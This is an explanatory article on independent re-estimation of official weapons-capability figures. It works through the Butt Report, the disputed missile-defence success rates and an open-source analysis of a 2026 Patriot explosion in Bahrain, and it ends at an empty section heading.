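# Independent re-estimation of official capability figures for weapons, strategic systems and AI

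## Official capability figures and who checks them

Governments, armed forces and companies publish figures for what their systems can do, such as the energy a warhead releases, the range of a missile, the share of incoming rockets a defence stops, or the number of tanks an air campaign destroyed. Governments also publish such figures about their rivals. Legislatures use these figures to decide funding and commanders use them to plan, but some are wrong by a wide margin. Independent re-estimation means deriving a figure again from evidence or methods that do not depend on the published one. A well-documented early case comes from the British night bombing of Germany in 1941.

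### The Butt Report

At the start of the Second World War, Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that attacked Germany, relied almost entirely on its crews' accounts to judge its raids. The first debriefings seemed encouraging, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. By 1941 the Air Ministry was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs fell. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted the pictures analysed, and David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, was given the job. Butt compared 633 photographs from night raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941 with the crews' claims. In his report, circulated on 18 August, he concluded that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

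The share varied widely with the target and the moonlight. It was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole, and one in ten over the Ruhr, the most important industrial district. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon.

A *stated figure* is a number for a system's performance or quantity that comes from the government, force or company responsible for it, or from a government describing a rival. The crews' claims became a stated figure once Bomber Command reported them to its superiors. Butt's figure of one in three was a *re-estimation* because he derived the same quantity from photographs instead of the crews' claims. An *independent analyst* is someone who did not produce the stated figure. Butt only just meets that definition. He did not work for Bomber Command, but he worked for the same government, and every photograph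 he used came from an RAF aircraft. Independence is a matter of degree, and an analyst's employer, funding and access to evidence all affect it.

A *success criterion* is the rule for what counts as a hit. Butt's was very generous, since he counted anything within five miles of the target as a hit. A circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles, and around most German towns much of that was farmland. The Air Staff's January 1941 plan for attacking oil plants had assumed an aiming error of no more than 300 yards. Butt allowed crews nearly thirty times that distance and most still missed, so a strict criterion doesn't explain the poor result.

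Accounts of the Butt Report disagree about its main figure. The report's text gives one in three. The Royal Air Force's own history of its operational research gives "about a quarter", which is Butt's figure for Germany alone. War History Online's *The Butt Report* gives one in five and applies it to crews who reported success. This looks like a confusion between two denominators, the sets of attempts that a success rate covers. Butt counted only aircraft recorded as having attacked, and warned that the share of all sorties would be lower. Air Staff planners in 1941 assumed that about two-thirds of the bombers they sent out would attack. A third of two-thirds is 22 per cent, or roughly one in five, so both fractions can describe the same nights.

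Senior RAF commanders called Butt's statistics faulty and commissioned a paper of their own. It appeared on 22 September and addressed a different question, estimating from bomb damage to British cities that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Cherwell, who had asked for Butt's check and had been right to doubt the earlier figure, produced an optimistic one himself the following March, in a paper on bombing German housing. Patrick Blackett, the navy's chief scientist, thought Cherwell's estimate of what bombing could achieve was 600 per cent too high.

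### Why official figures err

Haste explains part of the problem, because in wartime someone has to report on a raid the next morning, days before anyone can inspect the results. The first figures from the 1991 Gulf War also fell once people had time to check them. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, internal Pentagon reports suggested that the F-117A stealth aircraft had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, not 90 per cent, and that about half of the 288 Tomahawk cruise missiles fired had hit their targets, compared with an earlier figure of 85 per cent.

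Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, had evidence of poor bombing accuracy before he submitted his paper on the oil plan. In October 1940 Sir Richard Peirse of Bomber Command told him that between one in three and one in five of his aircraft found their primary target. The planners nevertheless assumed that half would. On 24 December a reconnaissance aircraft photographed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen that, by official estimates, had been attacked by 162 and 134 bombers. Neither plant had suffered major damage. Interpreters sent that finding to Portal and Peirse on 28 December, and Portal submitted his paper to the other service chiefs the next day. About a fortnight later he assured Churchill that the plan rested on actual experience of night operations.

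This sequence could have happened without anyone lying. An organisation holds several figures, and decision-makers tend to see the favourable one. People also have career and budget reasons to promote that figure. The argument over Butt's photographs was also about how many aircraft and how much industrial effort Bomber Command should get, and its commanders kept their planned allocation in the end.

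Secrecy stops outsiders from correcting official figures. Only a handful of officers received the Gelsenkirchen photographs. The Pentagon's lower figures for the F-117A and the Tomahawk stayed in classified reports while the public saw the higher ones. Governments have good reason to hide a weapon's weaknesses, since an enemy could exploit them. But classification also hides arithmetic mistakes, and the people best placed to spot them may never see the calculations.

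Governments sometimes misstate their strength deliberately, exaggerating it to deter an attack or understating it to achieve surprise or evade a treaty limit. Rivals' estimates tend to drift towards the worst case, because an intelligence officer who underrates an enemy may be blamed for a defeat, while few people will trace the money wasted by overrating one back to him. Both effects were present in the late 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet rocket production and American estimates allowed for what the Soviet Union might be building. Belief in a Soviet lead in long-range missiles lasted until satellite photographs disproved it in 1961.

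Officials do not always assume the worst about a rival, however, and whether their estimates are too high or too low depends on what the estimates are for. In December 1940 Britain's Ministry of Information reported that the Germans would not stand a quarter of the bombing the British had endured. That estimate was much too low, and it suited those who wanted to bomb German towns.

### Who does the checking

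In the United States, two bodies check weapons figures for Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which was the General Accounting Office until 2004, audits federal programmes. Its staff can ask a department for documents and interview its officials. They mostly test whether the evidence supports a claim, without producing their own estimates. The Congressional Research Service writes analyses for members. One of its specialists, Steven Hildreth, testified in 1992 on how little the army's own data could support its claims for the Patriot missile.

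Reviewers who have access to evidence do not necessarily have the right to publish it. *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in 2026, for the first time in more than twenty years, defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it "Controlled Unclassified Information".

The Pentagon also has its own Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), Congress created it in 1983 out of concern that the armed services were failing to test weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office oversees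 operational testing, which is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* distinguishes this from checking a weapon against its technical specification. Because DOT&E staff work inside the department whose figures they check, they see classified test data that no university group will see, but the secretary controls their posts.

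On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used that control in a memo limiting the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. He argued that the office performed redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported his claim that the change would save $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials conceded in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that weapons might reach the field sooner, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

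The best evidence on the effect of the changes is GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which found that they had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Action officers, who assess individual weapons, told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost ready access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. An August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), cites the audit as showing that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the oversight list from 265 programmes to 173. The signatories want the cuts reversed, and the action officers have an interest in their own workload. But civilian posts fell by three-quarters while programmes fell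 by only about a third, so each remaining civilian has far more to oversee. GAO describes a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

Outsiders have since lost some access as well. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that only holders of a military access card can enter. The Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern has some basis, since facts that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. But anyone who wanted the old volumes has had years to copy them, so the restriction mainly affects future reports. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Bloomberg that the statutes plainly require an unclassified report to be produced and posted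 online. POGO (2026) has posted its own archive of the reports.

Reviewers further from government have less access to secrets but more freedom to publish. Bodies such as the American Physical Society convene panels of physicists to calculate what the laws of physics allow a proposed weapon to do. Some panels have had security clearances, and others have worked from open literature. University groups usually have no clearance. Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prompted the Patriot inquiry using television footage that any viewer could have recorded. Seismologists are better placed than most, because the waves from an underground nuclear test cross borders and reach instruments that the testing state does not own. Open-source imagery analysts use commercial satellite pictures and photographs and videos from the ground, so they can count what is visible but have to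 infer what is under a roof.

AI evaluators, who test developers' models, have an access problem closer to a weapons auditor's than a seismologist's. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but to test an unreleased model or a version without its safeguards, evaluators need permission from the company whose figure they are checking.

### Four possible results

A stated figure is *confirmed* when a new estimate agrees with it within the errors of both, provided the check could have contradicted it. Post-war studies tested Butt's own finding in this way. They showed that 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country. The studies covered earlier months than Butt did and counted bombs rather than aircraft, so they support his finding without reproducing his number.

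A figure is *refined* when the evidence broadly supports the claim and changes the number or narrows its margin of error, as happened with the estimated energy of the first nuclear test, Trinity, which took place in July 1945.

An official claim is *unsupported* when the evidence offered does not establish it, and *refuted* when evidence shows it to be false. The US Army's early claims for Patriot were unsupported, since independent analysts said in 1992 that nobody could determine how many Iraqi missiles it had destroyed. Photographs refuted the claim that Bomber Command had put certain German oil plants out of action, because they showed the plants undamaged and working.

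Critics often treat an unsupported figure as a refuted one, but which it is can depend on the evidence available to the person judging it. In 1992, a reader of Time had good reason to doubt that the F-117A had a 90 per cent success rate, but could not check the classified reports behind the lower figure. An official with access to those reports could go further and call the 90 per cent figure refuted. A verdict therefore applies only to a particular body of evidence at a particular date. It also applies only to the figure itself, not to every conclusion people have drawn from it. Even with the lower figures, Time still judged the 1991 air campaign the most accurate in history.

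### The order of work

An analyst first establishes exactly what an official figure claims, because a success rate cannot be checked without a success criterion and a denominator. Before calculating anything, the analyst checks who recorded the evidence, why, and what is missing. The estimation method depends on the quantity. Analysts estimate nuclear yield, the energy released by an explosion, from debris, photographs and archives, or from seismic records if the test was underground. They assess missile defence from video, whose interpretation was disputed in the case of Patriot, or by counting launches and impacts. They estimate range from flight models, and losses and stockpiles from wreckage, imagery and production records. Analysts also need to state honestly how far off their estimates could be, because outsiders make mistakes too. They can apply the same steps to figures for AI systems,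 starting with scores from tests that outsiders can rerun and moving on to claims that only the developer can test.

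## Working out what a stated figure claims

Some stated figures are too incomplete to be right or wrong. Before collecting evidence, an analyst writes the claim as a list of fields and fills in what the speaker supplied.

- *Quantity and unit*: what the number measures, such as kilotons, kilometres or a percentage.
- *System and version*: the exact weapon, including its model and software. For an AI model this includes the harness, the software around the model during a test.
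- *Success criterion*: a hit, for example, or a destroyed warhead. The US Army changed its criterion for Patriot as the argument over the 1991 record went on.
- *Denominator*: in missile defence, this could be interceptors fired, incoming missiles engaged or all missiles launched.
- *Conditions*: the type of target, the presence of decoys, the time of day, the amount of warning.
- *Date*: when the speaker gave the figure and what period it covers. Some analysts wrongly carried a 50 per cent failure rate from one Iranian missile attack over to the next.
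- *Speaker and confidence*: who gave the figure, what they were in a position to know, and whether they offered it as a measurement, a forecast or an opinion.

A figure with an empty field cannot be tested, because its defenders can later fill the gap with whatever suits the evidence. Check Your Fact's *Does The Iron Dome Intercept 90% Of Ballistic Missiles?* (2025) examines a claim that named the wrong system. Daniel Flesch of the Heritage Foundation told the site that Israel's Iron Dome stops 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, but that Israel had used other systems, David's Sling and Arrow, against Iran's ballistic missiles. If someone says only that Israel intercepts 90 per cent, craters left by ballistic missiles cannot show whether the figure is right, because it may refer to rockets.

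American officials have often omitted several details needed to interpret their claims, such as the criterion for success and the denominator. Mostly Missile Defense's *Updated List of Claims about GMD Effectiveness* (2017), compiled by the analyst George Lewis, has 53 statements about the system that defends the United States against long-range missiles. Fewer than ten give a numerical chance of success. In 2005 the head of the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, promised a "better than zero chance" of an interception, a standard that almost any interceptor could meet. Two years earlier Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had told senators that effectiveness would be in the 90 per cent range. When a reporter asked the agency's director at the time, Ronald Kadish, about this, he answered that many things go into effectiveness and "Everybody can be right." He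 had a point, because there was no agreed criterion or denominator for judging the claims.

### The 97 per cent claim

The last entry on Lewis's list is from 11 October 2017, when President Donald Trump said in a Fox News interview that American missiles could "knock out a missile in the air 97 percent of the time" and that sending two would bring the target down.

Trump did not name the system, state any conditions or give a source. Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, points out that the only system defending the homeland is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD). Its interceptors are rockets in Alaska and California, each carrying a "kill vehicle" designed to destroy a warhead by colliding with it in space. Trump's remark about sending two implies that the figure was per interceptor, and Stein, Lewis and LaFoy (2017) took it that way in *97% Invincible*,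 an arms-control podcast.

The flight test record refutes 97 per cent as a figure for a single interceptor. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2019) lists 10 successes in 18 attempts, or 56 per cent, between 1999 and the end of 2018. The latest of those attempts took place in May 2017, so the total was the same when Trump spoke. If each interceptor had a 97 per cent chance of success, the probability of eight or more failures in 18 attempts would be about one in 46 million.

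The number makes more sense as the chance of stopping one incoming missile with a salvo of four interceptors. If each has a 56 per cent chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.556)^4 = 1 − 0.444^4 ≈ 0.96

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Hyping US Missile Defense Capabilities Could Have Grave Consequences* cites the Washington Post's fact-checker, Glenn Kessler, who traced the claim to nearly the same calculation. His version assumed that each interceptor had a 60 per cent chance of success, which gives 97 per cent. Earlier official statements also fit this reading. Aldridge told the senators that firing two interceptors at each target could achieve such rates, which would require each interceptor to work about 68 per cent of the time. In 2010 Patrick O'Reilly, then head of the agency, put the chance of stopping one missile flying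 from Tehran to New York "well in the high 90s". In 2017, after retiring, he said that a single interceptor had at least a 50 per cent chance of success when the system was set up in 2004. The two statements are compatible, since five interceptors with a 50 per cent chance each would stop the missile 97 per cent of the time.

Trump probably applied the figure for a salvo to a single interceptor. At 56 per cent each, two interceptors would stop the target about 80 per cent of the time. Stein and his co-hosts found the same overconfidence in a second shot in the memoir of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A colleague told Franks that one aircraft had a 50 per cent chance of success and that two would make it certain, when two would have had a 75 per cent chance.

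Such mistakes could affect a decision to go to war. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that a president who believed each interceptor had a 97 per cent chance of success might be tempted to strike North Korea first, expecting the defences to stop any retaliation.

### What the salvo figure assumes

Eighteen attempts are too few to establish the 56 per cent precisely. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 34 to 75 per cent. For a salvo of four interceptors, those limits become 81 and 99.6 per cent. The test record is therefore compatible with the 97 per cent figure, but also with nearly one warhead in five getting through.

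Independence is a more doubtful assumption. Multiplying the four chances of failure is valid only if one interceptor's failure tells us nothing about the others. But interceptors of one design share its flaws, and Grego mentions guidance problems that took nearly a decade to diagnose and fix. Suppose that a fifth of engagements fail for a cause that defeats every interceptor fired. To produce the same 56 per cent record, each interceptor would have to succeed 69 per cent of the time in the remaining engagements. Four shots would then give:

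0.8 × (1 − 0.306^4) ≈ 0.79

Firing more interceptors would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 80 per cent.

The one-fifth is only an illustration, and the published failures are not enough to work out the true share. In three of the eight failures, the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. These were in 2000, 2002 and 2013, with successes in between, so the fault did not disable every interceptor. But each test used only one interceptor, so nobody knows whether a second one fired minutes later would have failed in the same way.

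The calculation also covers only one incoming missile. Grego considered a case in which North Korea fired five and the United States sent four interceptors at each. If each interceptor had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of stopping its target, a single warhead would get through 6 to 13 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five got through would be 28 to 50 per cent. Even if the defence stopped each missile 97 per cent of the time, at least one of the five would get through 14 per cent of the time.

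The 97 per cent figure was unsupported for a salvo of four, because nobody had tested one. In December 2016 the Pentagon's test office had said that it could not quantify GMD's performance, because it lacked ground tests backed by accredited models.

### Different counts of the same tests

Even the count of 10 in 18 depends on how an analyst fills in the fields. Grego counted nine successes, and the difference is almost certainly a test in September 2006. *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego, 2025) explains that the agency scored that test as a hit, but the Pentagon's test office scored it as "no kill" because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow. According to the agency's own table, interception was not an objective of that test, or of one that failed in December 2004. Leaving both out gives nine in 16, which is still 56 per cent.

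The success rate also depends on which version of the interceptor is counted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), the ten tests up to February 2005 used prototype and surrogate components, not production interceptors. Counting only the eight later attempts arguably gives a fairer estimate for the interceptors now in silos. Five of those eight succeeded, or 63 per cent, but with so few attempts the 95 per cent interval widens to about 31 to 86 per cent.

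The agency has carried out two more intercept tests since 2017. In March 2019 it fired its first salvo, two interceptors at one intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM)-class target, as Janes reported. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) then listed 12 successes and eight failures, which add up to 20, but gave the number of attempts as 19. The agency had apparently counted successes by interceptor and attempts by test, which raised the success rate to 63 per cent. In December 2023 an interceptor hit an intermediate-range target, and American Machinist (2023) called this the programme's 13th intercept.

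| Way of counting | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Defense Agency, to 2018 | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Grego, to 2017 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| Attempts after February 2005, to 2018 | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Missile Defense Agency, to 2021 | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| By interceptor, to 2023 | 13 | 21 | 62% |
| By test, to 2023 | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| By test, to 2023, with 2006 as a failure | 11 | 20 | 55% |

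In an October 2025 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Edward Markey (2025) cited the American Physical Society's figure of 55 per cent over 20 tests, which matches the last row. He was objecting to an internal agency memo about *A House of Dynamite*, a film in which two interceptors miss a nuclear missile. The memo claimed a "100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". This is true, since the last failure was in July 2013, but there have been only four tests since then. An interceptor with an even chance of success would pass four in a row one time in 16. Starting the count in 2014 also leaves out three consecutive failures between 2010 and 2013.

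None of these rates will apply to the system's next interceptor. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that Lockheed Martin's new interceptor had not yet reached its design review in August 2026, after motor problems caused an 18-month delay.

### The dispute over realism

A missile defense system's hit rate is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real attack if the tests were much easier. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anti-Missile System Destroys ICBM Target*, the May 2017 test was the first against a target with the range of an ICBM. The Missile Defense Agency's director, Lieutenant General Sam Greaves, called it realistic and stressing. TRT World reported that, within days, the Pentagon's test office upgraded its assessment from a "limited" capability to a "demonstrated" one.

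Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Philip Coyle, a former head of the test office, examined the public data and disagreed. They objected mainly to the decoys. An attacker would make decoys resemble the warhead so that the kill vehicle would target the wrong object. Coyle said the decoys in the test looked like specks of sand beside a bright warhead. Greaves replied that the agency tests against the threats it expects adversaries could use. Outsiders cannot check that claim without the intelligence behind it.

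Coyle also said that GMD had never hit a target at night and that all but one of its intercept tests had taken place by day, with the sun out of the kill vehicle's view. Greaves answered that the system's radars do not need daylight. But the kill vehicle finds its target with infrared sensors, and Grego pointed out that sunlight warms the target and makes it stand out against the cold of space. The critics' argument is stronger, because Greaves defended the radars rather than the infrared sensors they had questioned.

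Easy tests are still useful because engineers use them to find faults, and a record full of old failures may understate the reliability of a repaired interceptor. Williams (2017), in *Why America Must Improve Its Missile Defense Systems*, called Trump's claim "perhaps poorly articulated" but thought some of the reaction to it also rested on questionable assumptions about reliability. Repairs don't resolve the objection about decoys, however, because an interceptor that works perfectly can still hit the wrong object.

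The test office, DOT&E, has become more careful in its wording. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, from its report for the 2025 financial year, DOT&E says GMD can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures and ranges above 3,000 kilometres, when the full network of sensors supports it. The office states these conditions but gives no percentage. It also lists the need for more realistic threats in testing among the system's main challenges. GMD's part in that year's flight tests was a simulated interception.

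### The 99.99 per cent figure

On 16 November 2026 Trump published another percentage, in response to an investigation by CBS's *60 Minutes* into Iranian attacks on American forces. TheWrap's *Trump Blasts New ‘60 Minutes’ Leadership as ‘Even Worse’* reports his claim that Iran had launched 8,000 to 9,000 attack drones and roughly 2,000 ballistic missiles since 28 February, and that only two drones and one missile had got through and killed Americans. He concluded that 99.99 per cent had been "shot down or, in any event, not caused U.S. deaths".

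TheWrap notes that nobody could independently verify the totals. Even if they are right, three failures among 10,000 to 11,000 weapons give a success rate of 99.97 per cent, so the failure rate was about three times what Trump's percentage implies.

The success criterion is a bigger problem, because it means the figure isn't an interception rate. A drone counts as a success for the defence if it crashes in the desert, destroys an empty hangar, wounds a soldier or kills someone who is not American. A base with no air defences could score well if everyone reached a shelter in time. CBS used satellite imagery and video to show that Iranian strikes had hit at least 31 US military and diplomatic sites in eight countries. The Daily Beast's *Trump Rages Over Devastating ‘60 Minutes’ Revelations* reports that more than 800 American personnel were wounded in the war. Hits on 31 sites suggest that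 at least ten times as many weapons got through as the three Trump counted.

To calculate an interception rate, an analyst needs the number of weapons the defences engaged and the number of those they stopped. Trump's post contains neither. Hindustan Times' *‘If they get me, you’re gone too’* still reported his claim as 99.99 per cent "shot down" and omitted the rest of the criterion.

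## Collecting evidence and testing it

Once an analyst knows exactly what a claimed figure means, the next step is to find evidence that does not depend on the person who claimed it. That evidence may be forged, or it may be genuine but unrepresentative because somebody chose what outsiders would see. It may also come from a different day or town.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Declassified records show what officials knew and what they told each other. In the United States, anyone can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act or ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. The agency can black out passages before releasing a document, and it tends to remove the details analysts most want, such as ranges, failure rates and anything that reveals an intelligence source. Reviewers are inconsistent, so analysts who compare two releases of the same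 document sometimes find in one what a reviewer removed from the other.

Most classified American records become public automatically only after 25 years, and agencies can hold the most sensitive ones for longer. By then the weapon may be out of service. The satellite photographs that disproved the supposed Soviet missile lead in 1961 stayed secret until President Clinton declassified them in 1995. An authentic record can also contain a false number. The RAF's files, for example, preserved its bomber crews' claims as well as Butt's report, which contradicted them.

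Physical samples can identify a weapon or help measure its effect. A serial number on a fragment may lead to the manufacturer, and trinitite, the glass that the Trinity test left in the desert, still holds traces of the explosion. But a fragment does not show who fired the weapon, and the government whose claim is in dispute often controls the site and collects the debris.

Seismic signals give the time, place and approximate size of an underground explosion, and no single government can easily fake or suppress them. Analysts cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size by the waves alone. An ordinary microphone can help over shorter distances, since sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre.

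Video shows the order and timing of events but makes distance from the camera hard to judge, so a missile that passes behind its target can appear to hit it. This problem was central to the dispute over news video of Patriot missiles in 1991. Satellite images show what changed on the ground between two dates, but rarely who caused the damage.

Insurance claims list addresses, dates and repair costs, and insurers have a financial reason to check them. But many property policies exclude war damage, so the claims may miss most of it. Casualty data show how many people an attack hurt, but usually not which weapon hurt them. A long list of sources can make a casualty figure look better supported than it is. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian harm, lists 24 sources for an explosion in Bahrain, but several repeat a ministry's announcement.

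When two official statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and an analyst can notice this without secret information. The contradiction does not show which one is wrong, but an embarrassing admission usually deserves more weight than a self-serving denial.

| Evidence | Check for forgery | Check for selection | Check of date and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassified records | Find a copy in another archive | Request the papers it cites and the replies to it | Separate the date of writing from the period described |
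| Physical samples | Send part to a second laboratory | Find out who collected them and what they left behind | Look for photographs of the object where it lay |
| Seismic and acoustic signals | Compare stations that different countries run | Check which stations were working and how weak a signal they can detect | Calculate the origin from several arrival times |
| Video | Look for edits and signs of AI generation | Look for the uncut version and other people's footage | Match landmarks, shadows and weather; find the earliest post |
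| Satellite images | Compare with another provider's image | Check which areas and dates the provider withheld | Use the date of capture, not of publication |
| Insurance and casualty data | Match names to hospital, burial or property records | Ask who had no insurance or was afraid to report | Remove duplicates and injuries from other attacks |
| Official statements | Go to the original post or transcript | Look for deleted or revised versions | Confirm that both describe the same event |

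A correct date can mislead readers who don't know which time zone it uses. Airwars dates the Bahraini interior ministry's first post about the explosion to 8 March 2026, although the explosion happened before dawn on 9 March. Airwars probably used London time, which is three hours behind Bahrain.

### The explosion in Bahrain

The explosion injured 32 people in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on Sitra island, ten days into the American and Israeli war with Iran. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. Russian and Iranian media said that an American Patriot interceptor had missed its target and hit the neighbourhood. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, replied "LIE" in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Bahrain Missile Strike Report Challenges Iran Blame, Suggests US-Operated Patriot Missile*.

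In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested the official account using public videos, photographs and satellite images. They concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot missile was over the neighbourhood when the explosion happened, and they believed the missile caused most of the damage. What happened matters for Patriot's record as well as for blame, because the launch could count as either a successful interception or a malfunction.

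The main evidence was a video of a Patriot launch posted on social media. The researchers matched the buildings in it to Road 1119 in Riffa, about a kilometre from a Patriot battery. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, confirmed the location and found a copy posted at about 2 a.m. on 9 March. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the video for Reuters and found "no obvious evidence that the video is fake". His finding does not prove that the video is genuine, but the location and the early post also count in its favour.

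Bahrain and the United States both operate Patriot batteries in the kingdom. Satellite images showed a battery at the Riffa site as early as August 2009, but Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024. The site's layout changed little after Bahrain ordered them in 2019. It has unpaved roads, protective walls and no permanent buildings, like an American site in Qatar. The two sites the researchers attributed to Bahrain have paved roads, munitions bunkers and mosques. This is good circumstantial evidence that the Riffa battery is American, but Bahrain would not say whose forces fired the missile.

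**Calculating the height.** In the video the missile flies low, angles downward and disappears behind a building. The top of the building was about 6 metres above the camera and 170 metres away, which gives a sight line 2.0 degrees above the horizontal. Lines from the possible launchers to the damaged area crossed the camera's line of sight 5.4 to 6.1 kilometres away. The camera was about 40 metres above sea level, so the missile's height was:

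height ≈ 40 m + distance × tan 2.0° + 2 to 3 m for the Earth's curvature

The researchers calculated 232 metres for the shorter distance and 255 metres for the longer one, and their final estimate was 240 metres, plus or minus 20. Because the missile was descending, this is an upper limit on its height when it exploded.

The margin of error looks too narrow. The missile was more than 30 times as far away as the building, so a one-metre error in the building's height would change the altitude estimate by 32 to 36 metres. But even a two-metre error would leave the missile below about 330 metres, so the conclusion that it was flying low still holds.

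A flash appeared 1.3 seconds after the missile disappeared. Lewis and colleagues print the missile's speed as 1.1 to 1.3 metres per second, but it would have moved less than two metres in that time. The distances require kilometres per second, which gives 1.4 to 1.7 kilometres of travel. A rough check supports the correction. The researchers used the sound of the launch to estimate that the flash came 10.8 to 11.9 seconds after lift-off. A missile that accelerated steadily and covered the 7.1 kilometres to the neighbourhood in that time would reach a final speed of 1.2 to 1.3 kilometres per second.

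The missile disappeared 1.7 kilometres short of the damaged area if it came from the westernmost launcher, but only one kilometre short if it came from the easternmost. The timing therefore fits the western launcher well. A missile from the eastern launcher would have overshot the centre of the damage by at least 400 metres, unless it was flying more slowly than the researchers estimated.

The explosion is inaudible in the video. The damaged houses in Mahazza were about 7.4 kilometres from the camera, so the sound would have taken nearly 22 seconds to arrive, and the clip ends about 19 seconds after the flash. The silence rules out an explosion much closer than 6.3 kilometres but is equally consistent with one further away than Mahazza.

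Reuters put the flash about eight seconds into the clip, while the researchers' table puts it at 10.1 seconds. With either time, the clip ends before the sound would have arrived. IBTimes UK made a more serious error, reporting that the flash came 1.3 seconds before the clip ended. An analyst who relied on that figure could conclude from the silence only that the explosion was more than about 440 metres away.

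To explain the damage, the researchers considered the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone with a 50-kilogram warhead, and two kinds of Patriot interceptor. The PAC-2 carries an 84-kilogram warhead, with perhaps 50 kilograms of explosive and 30 of metal fragments. The PAC-3 carries only about 330 grams. It might have had more than 50 kilograms of unburned propellant left, but a fragmentation warhead explains the shrapnel holes in one house better than propellant does.

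The researchers could not tell from the size of the explosion whether it was a drone or a PAC-2, because their explosive loads are similar, but the pattern of damage was more useful. A Shahed normally explodes on impact, but satellite images showed no crater, and the damage extended along four streets. The house with the shrapnel holes was 120 metres further along the missile's path. The researchers concluded that a PAC-2 had exploded in the air at a height of 100 metres or less, and that its momentum had carried fragments forward.

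### Which explanation fits best

Lewis and colleagues considered four explanations. They thought it most likely that the battery had fired two interceptors at one target and that the second had malfunctioned. The video shows a steep smoke trail from an earlier launch and the second missile flying much lower. They thought it least likely that the Patriot had missed a drone and fallen into the sea while the drone exploded over the houses. The drone would have had to explode just as the missile passed and scatter its fragments along the missile's path.

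They placed two other possibilities between these, without clearly ranking one above the other. The battery might have fired at a false radar signal, or the Patriot might have hit a real drone at low altitude. Bahrain adopted the second explanation on 21 March, when it acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot was involved. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the missile had intercepted an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives, and that neither the missile nor the drone had hit the ground directly. The spokesperson called any suggestion of a malfunction factually incorrect.

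The revised account contradicts Central Command's statement that a drone struck the neighbourhood. It is harder to test than the original, because a drone that exploded in the air would not leave a crater either. The fragments' path does not settle the question, since a Patriot that hit a drone would also throw fragments forward.

The researchers' case for a malfunction therefore depends heavily on the absence of drone debris. This is weak evidence, because a Patriot was certainly there and neither they nor Reuters obtained pictures of any Patriot debris. Bahraini authorities had access to the site and released their own photographs. Human Rights Watch documented arrests of people who had posted videos of attacks, and several people Reuters approached declined to speak for fear of reprisals, so drone debris could easily have existed without pictures of it reaching the public.

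Three outside experts who read the analysis for Reuters found no reason to dispute it, and an audio specialist found the silence consistent with an explosion over the damaged houses. Their assessments strengthen the finding that a Patriot exploded there but do little to show why. Neither government has produced evidence of a drone, so Bahrain's claim of a successful interception is unsupported. The malfunction is plausible but unproven. Airwars still classed responsibility for the explosion as "contested" in July.

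### Satellite images withheld in 2026

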